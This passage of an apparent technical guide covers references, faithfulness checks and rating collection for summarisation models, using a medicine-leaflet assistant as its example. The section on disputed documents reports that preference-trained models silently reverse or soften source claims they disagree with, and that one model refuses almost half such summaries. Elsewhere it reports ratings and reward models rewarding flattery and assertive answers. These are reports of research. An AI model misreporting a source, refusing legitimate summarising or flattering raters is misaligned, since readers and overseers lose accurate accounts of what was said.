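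Weak references also make it hard to tell why feedback worked. The supervised models learned from whatever posters had written, while the feedback models also learned from the choices of paid, trained raters. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have had raters spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for SFT, which they couldn't afford. Their experiment is convincing evidence that feedback improved on imitating Reddit posters, but it doesn't show how much feedback would add to SFT on carefully written summaries.

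### Good references against frontier models

Later studies suggested that models had matched or overtaken human summarisers. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that people overwhelmingly preferred summaries from GPT-3, given only a description of the task, to those from models fine-tuned on large summary datasets. It also found that automatic measures, with or without references, couldn't reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) replaced the poor news references with summaries by paid freelance writers, and people rated the best model's summaries as comparable to these. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reported that summaries by models such as GPT-4 were more fluent and more factual than human references.

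*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) found that summaries by language models received 83% of the votes for the best summary of a scientific paper. But each vote was between one human summary and two model summaries, so random voting would have given the models 67%. The test used only 30 samples, and the paper's authors said they were not claiming that the models' summaries were superior.

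Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (June 2026) reported the opposite result with much stronger models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. They gave the models detailed instructions but did not fine-tune them. For each of 1,820 documents, three people ranked the human reference and the five models' summaries, which they saw in random order without knowing who had written them. They also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

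The human reference ranked above a model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of document. It led all five models on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Length can't easily explain the human lead, because the human summaries were shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries.

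Liu and colleagues worried that the models' training data had included the published references. They paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, giving them the same instructions as the models and up to two hours per summary. The table shows how far the human summaries led the five models' average on those 120 documents, first with the published references and then with the new ones.

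| Documents | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | +0.40 → +0.45 | +0.34 → +0.38 | −0.10 → −0.08 |
| Scientific papers | +0.34 → +0.43 | +0.37 → +0.45 | −0.11 → −0.08 |
| Groups of news articles | +0.38 → +0.44 | +0.32 → +0.38 | −0.06 → −0.08 |
| Conference talks | +0.35 → +0.39 | +0.29 → +0.32 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| EU laws | +0.45 → +0.51 | +0.38 → +0.44 | −0.05 → −0.05 |

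The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew for every kind of document. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had already seen the published references, which hid part of the gap. The lead may also have grown because the new writers followed the same instructions as the models, while the original writers had followed different ones. The changes are also small for a sample of only 24 documents of each kind.

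### Why the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues give several reasons for the earlier results. When people make only one overall choice, they may reward smooth writing and overlook missing information. Language models used as judges can score their own writing too highly. Many tests of factual accuracy check a summary only against its source, so they count true information from outside the source as an error.

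They used the scientific papers to show the effect of checking summaries only against the source. The human references for these papers were news articles, whose writers often added background that the paper left out. When the checking programs could use only the paper, they found support for 68.9% of the claims in the human articles and an average of 74.1% in the models' summaries. When the programs could also search the web, the human summaries' scores recovered. On the other four kinds of document, the human summaries had scored about 6 points higher even without the web.

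This is a good argument about truth, but faithfulness to the source is a separate matter. If a leaflet assistant adds a fact that the leaflet doesn't support, that is a problem even if the fact is true.

The explanation about overall choices is less convincing, because the win rates of 66% to 90% also come from an overall ranking. Scoring the four qualities separately may have made people pay more attention to content when they ranked the summaries. But since the newer models are stronger than those in the earlier studies, better references, harder documents and different raters probably explain much of the reversal.

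There is some evidence for the last two. On the scientific papers, where language models also acted as judges, the human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest. A leaflet of two thousand words may therefore show a smaller gap than a novel. Liu and colleagues accepted only 167 of 787 applicants as raters, choosing those whose scores were close to an expert's, and removed those whose scores later drifted from the group's. Agreement among the rest was high, at 0.70 or above on a scale where 1 is perfect.

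By contrast, *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reported an average agreement of only 0.044 among experts who compared pairs of summaries, many of them similar in quality. It warns that a stricter procedure can produce "artificial" agreement that hides differences in what readers want. Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that careful readers with shared standards find more information in good human summaries. They are weaker evidence of which summary an ordinary reader would choose, and they don't show how well a model would perform after fine-tuning on references of that quality.

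### Choosing references and measures

A developer who wants a model to summarise medicine leaflets should first decide what a patient must learn from the summary alone. The developer can then give the same written instructions to the model and to the pharmacists who write the reference summaries. The pharmacists should also get exactly the same text as the model. If they add something from their own knowledge, the developer should put its source in the prompt or remove it from the reference.

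The developer should test existing references before training on them, by asking people to compare a sample with a crude alternative, such as the leaflet's opening sentences cut to the same length. If people often prefer the alternative, reading the worst references should show whether they omit key points, add unsupported ones or were written for a different reader. Training on a few hundred good references may then work better than training on thousands of poor ones, though hardly anyone has tested this directly for summaries.

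For testing, the developer needs new, unpublished references, ideally two or more for each leaflet. A stronger model could write them cheaply. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced a dataset's original references with model-written ones, citing evidence that better references bring automatic scores closer to people's preferences. But summaries would then score well for resembling that model's, even if it tends to leave out information that a pharmacist would include.

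ROUGE is a reasonable way to spot problems during training. A sudden fall in the average over several hundred leaflets may mean that a checkpoint has started to cut its summaries short or write in the wrong format. ROUGE shouldn't be used to judge which of two summaries of a leaflet is better, to reward a model, or to choose between two good models with slightly different scores.

People should make the final comparison, without knowing which summary is the reference. They should choose a winner and also score coverage, faithfulness and ease of reading separately, because a model may lose on coverage and win on style. The developer should record the summaries' lengths and calculate the win rate with and without a correction for length. With only 100 leaflets and one choice for each, a win rate of 61% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true figure could be barely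 above half. Any published win rate should come with a description of who wrote the references and for whom, because the meaning of a 61% win rate depends heavily on whether the references came from hurried forum posters or pharmacists.

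## Checking that summaries report what the source says

People can prefer a summary that makes claims its source doesn't support, especially if they compare it with a reference summary and don't reread the source. A faithfulness check compares the summary with the source.

Suppose an old leaflet for a cough syrup reads, "An opened bottle keeps for six weeks. Do not give this syrup to children under two." The manufacturer has since shortened the period to four weeks. Shaking the bottle is good advice, but the leaflet doesn't mention it.

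| Summary | Faithful to the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps for six weeks once opened. Not for children under two. | Yes | No, the period is out of date |
| It keeps for four weeks once opened. Not for children under two. | No, it alters the period | Yes |
| It keeps for six weeks once opened. Shake before use. | No, it adds advice and drops the warning | Only the advice to shake |

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls an alteration of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an addition to it an extrinsic hallucination. Omissions are harder to classify because every summary leaves something out, but dropping the warning about children is a fault, since a parent needs it.

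### Splitting a summary into claims

Most current checkers use a language model to split the summary into short claims, then ask a model whether the source supports each one. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, compute the score as

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The first summary of the leaflet scores 2/2 and the other two score 1/2. Claims are often tested with an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A general language model can also do this. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to answer yes or no for each claim and, after a "no", to describe what the source fails to support.

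Each claim has to make sense without the others. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces a claim that "he" received the prize, which a checker can't verify without knowing who "he" is. The splitting prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) therefore tells the model to replace pronouns with names. It also tells the model to put one fact in each sentence and leave nothing out.

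Models now split text into claims fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims and found one factual error and 13 claims that needed their context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports splitting faults in 11 of 120 passages, five of them small changes of meaning. Correcting the faults by hand made little difference to the scores.

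Checkers also make errors when they compare a claim with the source. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), they tend to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. If a summary says that the syrup keeps for six weeks in the fridge, a checker may find "six weeks" in the leaflet and pass the whole claim, even if the leaflet doesn't support the part about the fridge.

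Splitting summaries into smaller claims reduces that risk but gives the checker more chances to be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) analyses two datasets whose summary sentences contain about five claims each. Under its strict rule, a sentence is faithful only if the source supports all of its claims. A checker that correctly passed 95% of supported claims, with independent errors, would reject about 23% of faithful sentences.

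Even a perfect claim checker would miss omissions. The summary "It keeps for six weeks once opened" scores 1/1 although it leaves out the warning about children. Maynez and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect entailment score by copying the source's first sentence, and recommend combining the score with a metric such as ROUGE, which compares the summary to a reference summary.

### Unsupported statements in human references

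Maynez and colleagues measured how often references contain unsupported statements, using 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that uses each article's introductory sentence as its reference summary. Three trained annotators marked any words that the rest of the article didn't support. 76.9% of the references contained at least one word that all three marked. Additions appeared in 73.1% of the references and alterations in 7.4%.

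The journalists had mostly added background they knew. In an XSum-style example from *FEQA* (2020), the source mentions only "Ms Wood", while the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Maynez and colleagues assumed such additions were true and didn't check them.

A model trained on these pairs also learns to add details, but it may not have the journalist's knowledge. One model trained on XSum summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, by stating that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected. Even the most faithful of the four models tested put unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries. The annotators agreed that this content was true in only 7.8% of all its summaries.

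The references probably don't explain all of this, because the models altered information from the article in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues didn't train a model on cleaned references for comparison, and their models were small by current standards.

### Training on pairs that two checkers agree on

Preference training can work without reference summaries. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) had each model write two similar summaries of a document, so that a difference in score would be more likely to come from a fact than from style. They then scored both summaries with two checkers that take little compute: SBERTScore, which compares vectors that represent the meanings of sentences, and SummaC, which tests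 for entailment.

The researchers kept a pair only if both checkers preferred the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. They trained on the rest with DPO, which makes the preferred summary more probable relative to the other. The table gives scores from AlignScore, an automatic checker they hadn't used to label the pairs, and shows how often ChatGPT preferred the new model's summary to the starting model's.

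| Model | AlignScore, news | AlignScore, Reddit | ChatGPT's preference, news / Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 51.4% / 47.2% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 44.2% / 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 42.0% / 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 39.0% / 40.8% |

The older models improved most. The newer ones improved only slightly, partly because they had less room to improve. The scores are also slightly inflated, since each is the better result from two ways of making the pairs. Using two checkers was safer than using one, because using only one sometimes left Llama and DeepSeek below their starting scores. Discarding cases where the checkers disagreed helped in 11 of 16 comparisons and hurt in the other five.

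On Reddit posts, Ye and colleagues found that training on people's overall preferences lowered AlignScore by 1.2 to 11.8 points for all three models they tried. Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020, when people rated their feedback-trained summaries as more accurate than the supervised ones. The two studies used different models, preference training and measures, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a new summariser.

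Ye and colleagues did not ask people to judge their models' summaries. AlignScore tests for entailment, as SummaC does, so the trained models may partly have learned to satisfy that kind of test. ChatGPT preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of the eight comparisons, and its explanations suggest that the new models were leaving out details. Ye and colleagues consider this a sensible way to avoid errors. But a leaflet assistant could also avoid errors by leaving out the kidney warning, and neither SummaC nor AlignScore would necessarily penalise the omission.

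A reward can include coverage to discourage this. Mei and colleagues trained a conversation summariser partly on scores from a model, weighted 40% towards covering the key information and 20% towards faithfulness. They also rewarded similarity to a reference and a suitable length. They report clear gains in faithfulness on SAMSum, a set of English chat conversations.

### When a model disagrees with the document

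Most tests of faithfulness use documents that don't conflict with what a model learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report claims that do. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two in a pair differed only in the claim. For example, one might conclude that babies should sleep on their backs, and the other that they sleep most safely on their stomachs.

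The researchers asked 22 models and checkpoints from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged a summary faithful if it kept the document's claim and the certainty with which the document stated it. Summaries that reported the claim and then added a clearly separate disclaimer also counted as faithful. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents the summarising model should agree with, minus the percentage for those it should dispute.

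Every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a version of Tülu 3 8B trained without safety data to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The released checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B show when that model's gap grew.

| Tülu 3 70B | Faithful when it agrees | Faithful when it disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 |
| After RL | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

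After DPO, the gap was 63.4 points on safety topics (misinformation and social stereotypes) and 21.0 points on plain facts and mathematics. It was close to zero on contested subjects such as immigration policy, where the model was less likely to have a firm belief.

The most harmful failure was silent reversal, as when a summary says a study recommended that babies sleep on their backs although the study recommended the opposite. On safety topics, the 70B model silently reversed the source in 6.2% of its summaries of disputed documents after SFT and 46.9% after DPO, while faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Other models' failures were easier to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents and reversed only 1.3%.

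The 46.9% comes from runs with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without that prompt, the same checkpoint silently reversed 27.2% of the claims, and another 17.4% of its summaries used words such as "falsely" that signaled disagreement with the source. The overall gap hardly changed, at 27.9 points, so the increase after DPO is large with or without the prompt, but the prompt affects how often the disagreement goes unsignaled. Zahraei and colleagues also argue that DPO removed the hedges that would have exposed the changes. On safety topics, however, only 2.3% of summaries were hedged after SFT, and the share rose to 4.9% after DPO.

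Zahraei and colleagues also tested models on the task an automatic checker performs. The models read a document and its claim and judged whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Across 19 open-weight checkpoints, the average gap on safety topics was 33.0 points. A checker built on one of these models could reject a faithful summary because the claim it reports is false.

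### Why the gap grows

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that training on the preference data penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only lightly for misreporting a document. The model would then learn to change claims it treats as false, even in summaries.

They tested part of this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on all of Tülu 3's data and once without the conversations that a classifier had marked as safety-related. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training equal. The table shows the gap in points.

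| Training data | After SFT | After DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| Without safety conversations | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11.5 |

In both runs, more than 40% of the final gap was already there after SFT, though DPO contributed more. That share is much larger than the released 70B checkpoints suggest, but it includes any gap the base model already had.

Removing the safety data improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, but slightly reduced it on facts and mathematics. It also cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. Safety training therefore seems to cause some of the unfaithfulness on safety topics, but most of the overall gap remained without it. The paper's description of safety data as "a primary driver" on those topics is stronger than the overall result supports.

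A test of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter reward model also complicates the explanation. Given matched responses, the model scored the faithful one higher in 78.6% of cases on safety topics and 97.4% on contested subjects, which suggests that the signal still favoured faithfulness on safety topics, but less strongly. For responses that models had actually written, its scores showed no clear preference on safety topics.

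Changing the preference pairs did help. When Zahraei and colleagues reran DPO on the released Tülu 3 8B SFT model with faithful summaries of disputed documents as the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, still above the SFT model's 6.3. They did not compare DPO with another algorithm on the same data, so the wider gap after DPO could come from the preference data or from the way DPO learns from it.

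### Real health posts and the case for correction

The documents were artificial, and their forceful style may have encouraged reversals. The claims in a pair could also differ in more than whether they were true. Nearly three quarters of the safety pairs concerned social bias, so a model might change a false claim partly because it was insulting.

To test more natural text, Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The posts averaged 38 words. Depending on the model, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful with the ordinary prompt, and 16.8% to 41.8% when the model had to reason first. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, and only 2 of all 4,592 summaries silently reversed it.

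These results suggest that silent reversal is much less common in everyday health text. They don't show how much of the softening came from disagreement, because the posts had no matched versions with true claims. The scoring rules also count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging when the source presents its claim as proven, though readers may need that attribution in a summary of an anonymous health post.

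Using a model as judge seems a smaller problem. Five people labelled 100 of the outputs from the main experiment, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched the judge's every time. The sample is too small to rule out errors on rare kinds of response, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

Correcting dangerous claims can also protect readers. A parent who reads that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs could act on it. But if a pharmacist uses summaries to look for dangerous leaflets, correcting a claim without saying so hides the error. Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that serves both readers, such as "The study recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs. Note: this contradicts established safety advice." They limit their argument to requests to report a source, and agree that a model should intervene when somebody asks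 what to do.

The researchers tried instructing models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement. With this instruction, GPT-4o's faithfulness on disputed documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, because the instruction also ruled out the separate disclaimers Gemma had been using. None of their summary prompts asked for the source's claim and a separate note about any disagreement, which would be the natural instruction to try for a leaflet assistant.

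## Collecting ratings of responses

A correct answer about a missed tablet can still be too long, leave out a warning, or sound so certain that nobody checks it. A model can learn from ratings to avoid these faults, but only if the raters notice them and have a way to record them.

### Scores, thumbs and pairwise choices

Raters can score each response on its own, say from 1 to 7, which lets a developer compare answers to different questions. But people use scales differently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and gave them up. Two good raters often gave different scores to responses of the same quality. Scores could bunch at 7 and 8, which let careless raters pass quality checks with simple tricks. Raters' standards also drifted as the model changed during training.

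A thumbs up or down is a score with only two values. Users can give one with a click, so these ratings are easy to collect. But a thumbs down could mean that a response gave the wrong dose of a drug or only that its tone was dull. Thumbs ratings can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in 2025.

In a pairwise comparison, raters pick the better of two responses, so they don't need to share a scale. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a study of search results, cites several earlier papers in which pairwise comparisons improved agreement between raters. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that comparisons are more easily biased by the length and order of the responses. Choices can also go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice. Many developers also ask raters how much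 better the winner is, but train only on which response won.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5 score responses and, separately, choose between pairs of the same responses. They turned each pair of scores into a win or a tie and compared the result with the choice.

| Result of the two formats | People, 500 comparisons | GPT-3.5, 42,000 comparisons |
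|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree in about 60% of cases, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. When both formats produced a winner, human raters' results conflicted about a third of the time. Some of that conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters. Even within the pairwise format, one person agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

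Scores and choices agreed much better in a later study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), where the same raters scored both responses and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Raters who had just written down two scores may have felt bound by them, and averaging over several raters also removed some noise. The choices still added detail, since raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores.

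Neither helpfulness scores nor choices between two responses were clearly better for training. On a test of picking the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues' reward model got 93.0% when trained on scores and 91.5% when trained on choices alone. Including the strength of each choice raised the result for choices to 92.7%, so it may be wasteful to discard that information.

The rating format also affects how much a model appears to improve in later tests. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices between two answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between two answers, the choice-based model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-based model by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the choice-based model raised it by 4.3 points and the score-based model by 5.0. A developer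 who tests only in the format used for training may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Wang and colleagues' form combines some advantages of both formats. It has no tie option, which pushes raters to look for small differences, but raters can choose "Neither response is valid" when both are bad.

### One overall judgement or several

A single overall judgement is quick, but each rater has to decide how much a missing warning should count against a clear response. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to weigh such qualities consistently, even when they rated summaries themselves.

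Overall scores can also give too little weight to accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score responses from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than making false statements or misreporting the user's text.

NVIDIA had contractors score the 37,120 responses in *HelpSteer* (2023) separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The company had found that responses in an earlier dataset were mostly helpful but sometimes inaccurate, oversimplified or too long. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses the same five scores. From the first dataset to the second, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 0.26 to 0.06, while that between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

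Encouragingly, raters didn't equate wordiness with helpfulness. But the correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness score gives a developer little extra information. Raters may have cared most about correctness, or they may have formed an overall impression and filled in the other scores to match.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of the second problem. They sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but no more likely to be false. Raters still marked more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Asking raters to score accuracy and style separately therefore doesn't guarantee that one score won't influence the other, so it is safer to have different people rate each.

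The later HelpSteer datasets record which responses annotators preferred. HelpSteer2-Preference added these preferences, their strength and written reasons for them to the existing scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 comparisons, more than half of them from specialists in science, programming or particular languages.

### Experts, hired raters, users and models

A pharmacist may notice a dangerous omission that a lay rater would miss, but pharmacists are expensive and may not know what confuses patients. Hired raters can check an answer against a leaflet if they have enough time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 to have a pair of responses scored and £0.60 to have the pair checked for errors.

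Users ask real questions and know whether an answer helped them, but they may not know whether it was right. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public site for comparing models, and warns that some users may vote without reading both responses or favour a model because it replied faster. It also lists length, confidence and emojis as possible influences on votes, but doesn't measure their effects.

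Language models are by far the cheapest raters. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 pairwise choices, or about one cent per choice. GPT-3.5 matched the verdict of three people 60.5% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did. Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses to remove the effect of order, and recorded a tie if it preferred a different response the second time. This produced many ties, which are useless for training on choices.

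A model can agree with people's ratings about as often as another person does and still have a consistent bias. When several people rate the same response, their errors partly cancel, but a model that rates it again tends to repeat its error. Model ratings are most useful for large sets of easy comparisons, with people checking a sample and handling the cases that need expertise.

### Measuring agreement

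Suppose two raters judge 100 leaflet answers. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater accepting ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the answers, but some of that agreement would happen by chance, because each accepts 80 answers and rejects 20. If each picked which 80 answers to accept at random, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% agreement.

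Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The low kappa points to a real weakness, because each rater rejected 20 answers and the other rejected only 10 of those. If both raters had accepted 40 answers, both had rejected 40 and they had disagreed on 20, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

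Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all answers are acceptable. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.71 for the first example, where kappa is 0.375. Hosking and colleagues used AC1 and got 0.94 for spotting refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check. A developer should report the raw counts along with either measure, since the two can differ widely on the same ratings.

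For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Wang and colleagues' raw choices had a weighted kappa of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those were far apart, which raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. This final figure describes the cleaned dataset, so it is a poor guide to how often two raters agree.

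Some of the discarded disagreement may reflect real differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of responses with four ratings each. It found that raters favoured different responses in about 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs with only slight preferences or ties. If two pharmacists disagree about whether an answer should mention a rare side effect, their reasons may be more useful than an average of their ratings.

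### How OpenAI changed its rater management

High agreement among raters doesn't make their ratings reliable if they share a bad shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked freelancers to pick the best of four summaries. The instructions penalised unsupported information but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, so raters who looked for copying could work quickly. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones by wide margins.

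The researchers hired raters through the company Scale AI, which tested freelancers on questions that trusted raters had already answered. They fed new ratings into training continuously, so a bad rater's work could affect the model before anyone caught it, and they noticed the problem too late.

Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Ziegler's, switched to collecting ratings in large batches, which left time for checks between rounds of training. They paid raters to train, immediately explained their own choices on some examples, and kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. About 10% to 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters, give feedback and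 dismiss the worst. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room and held video calls about disagreements.

The table shows how often people picked the same Reddit summary. The figures in brackets correct for chance in the same way as kappa, assuming that random raters would pick each option equally often.

| Task | Chance | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
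| 2020, better of two | 50% | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about as well in both studies, while their agreement with raters improved greatly. The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% where its appendix gives 38%, but using 46% would raise the corrected figure only to 0.28. The 77% comes from one type of comparison and excludes cases where either person had no preference. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% across the whole training set.

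Better management led the raters to share the researchers' standards, which is valuable only if those standards are good. Some disagreements were still worth keeping in the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence ratings, or ratings from people with poor agreement, generally made the reward model less accurate.

### Tone, length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowd workers to find the errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. Their results exclude refusals.

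| Tone of the answers | Workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so each figure rests on about 60 answers at most, but sampling error can't easily explain the elevenfold gap for assertive answers. The cautious answers were shorter, though, which left less to get wrong. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though good answers may just seem more assertive. A model trained on such ratings could learn to hide doubts that it should express.

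Evidence that raters prefer longer responses is weaker than often assumed, at least for human raters. Hosking's raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Most of the pairs were close in length, so the small average difference doesn't rule out a stronger effect when one response is much longer.

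Formatting has a clearer association with people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular collection of preference data. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The structured responses may also have had better content, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate mainly one feature, such as length, structure or jargon. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while reward models trained on the collection tended to score them higher than the originals.

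Models used directly as raters also disagreed with people, most of all about length and vagueness. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found a milder bias toward length in ratings of long-form answers to questions. GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it picked a longer answer over the concise one that people preferred. These are older models, so a developer should test a new one for the same bias by having it compare answers with padded versions of the same answers.

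### A model instruction for raters

Asking raters to look for errors before they give an overall score can help them take accuracy into account. When Hosking and colleagues did this, the overall score reflected the errors more closely. Stiennon and colleagues' scoring guide also limited a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, to 5 out of 7 for accuracy. The following instruction for the leaflet assistant uses both ideas. The developer should show the two answers in random order and, if the budget allows, give steps 2 and 4 to different people.

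1. Read the patient's question and the leaflet. Before you open the answers, note what the patient needs to be told.

2. **Accuracy.** Check every statement in each answer against the leaflet. Mark anything that the leaflet contradicts or doesn't support. Then give each answer one label: "no errors", "minor error", "error that could affect the patient's safety" or "can't tell". Ignore length, layout and tone. Check a confident sentence as carefully as a hesitant one.

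3. **Completeness.** Compare each answer with your note and write down anything important that is missing. Don't give credit for extra information the patient doesn't need.

4. **Style.** Suppose both answers were equally accurate and complete. Which would be easier for the patient to read and use, and is it slightly better or much better?

5. **Overall.** Choose the answer you would give the patient. Never choose one with an error or omission that could affect the patient's safety, however well it reads. If both have one, choose "neither". If you chose "can't tell" in step 2, send the pair to a pharmacist.

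## Training a model on ratings

Developers can train a model on ratings in several ways, from having it copy the best-rated answers to using reinforcement learning with a second model that predicts the ratings. All of these methods make highly rated answers more likely, even if the raters were wrong.

Suppose a user of the leaflet assistant has missed a tablet and asks whether to take two tonight. The model has a 0.7 probability of giving a plain, correct answer, which is to take one tablet. It has a 0.3 probability of giving a polished answer that offers sympathy and a tidy explanation but wrongly recommends two. Raters who don't check the leaflet choose the polished answer 62% of the time. A real model has a vast number of possible answers, but two are enough to show what each method does with such ratings.

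### Keeping the best-rated answers

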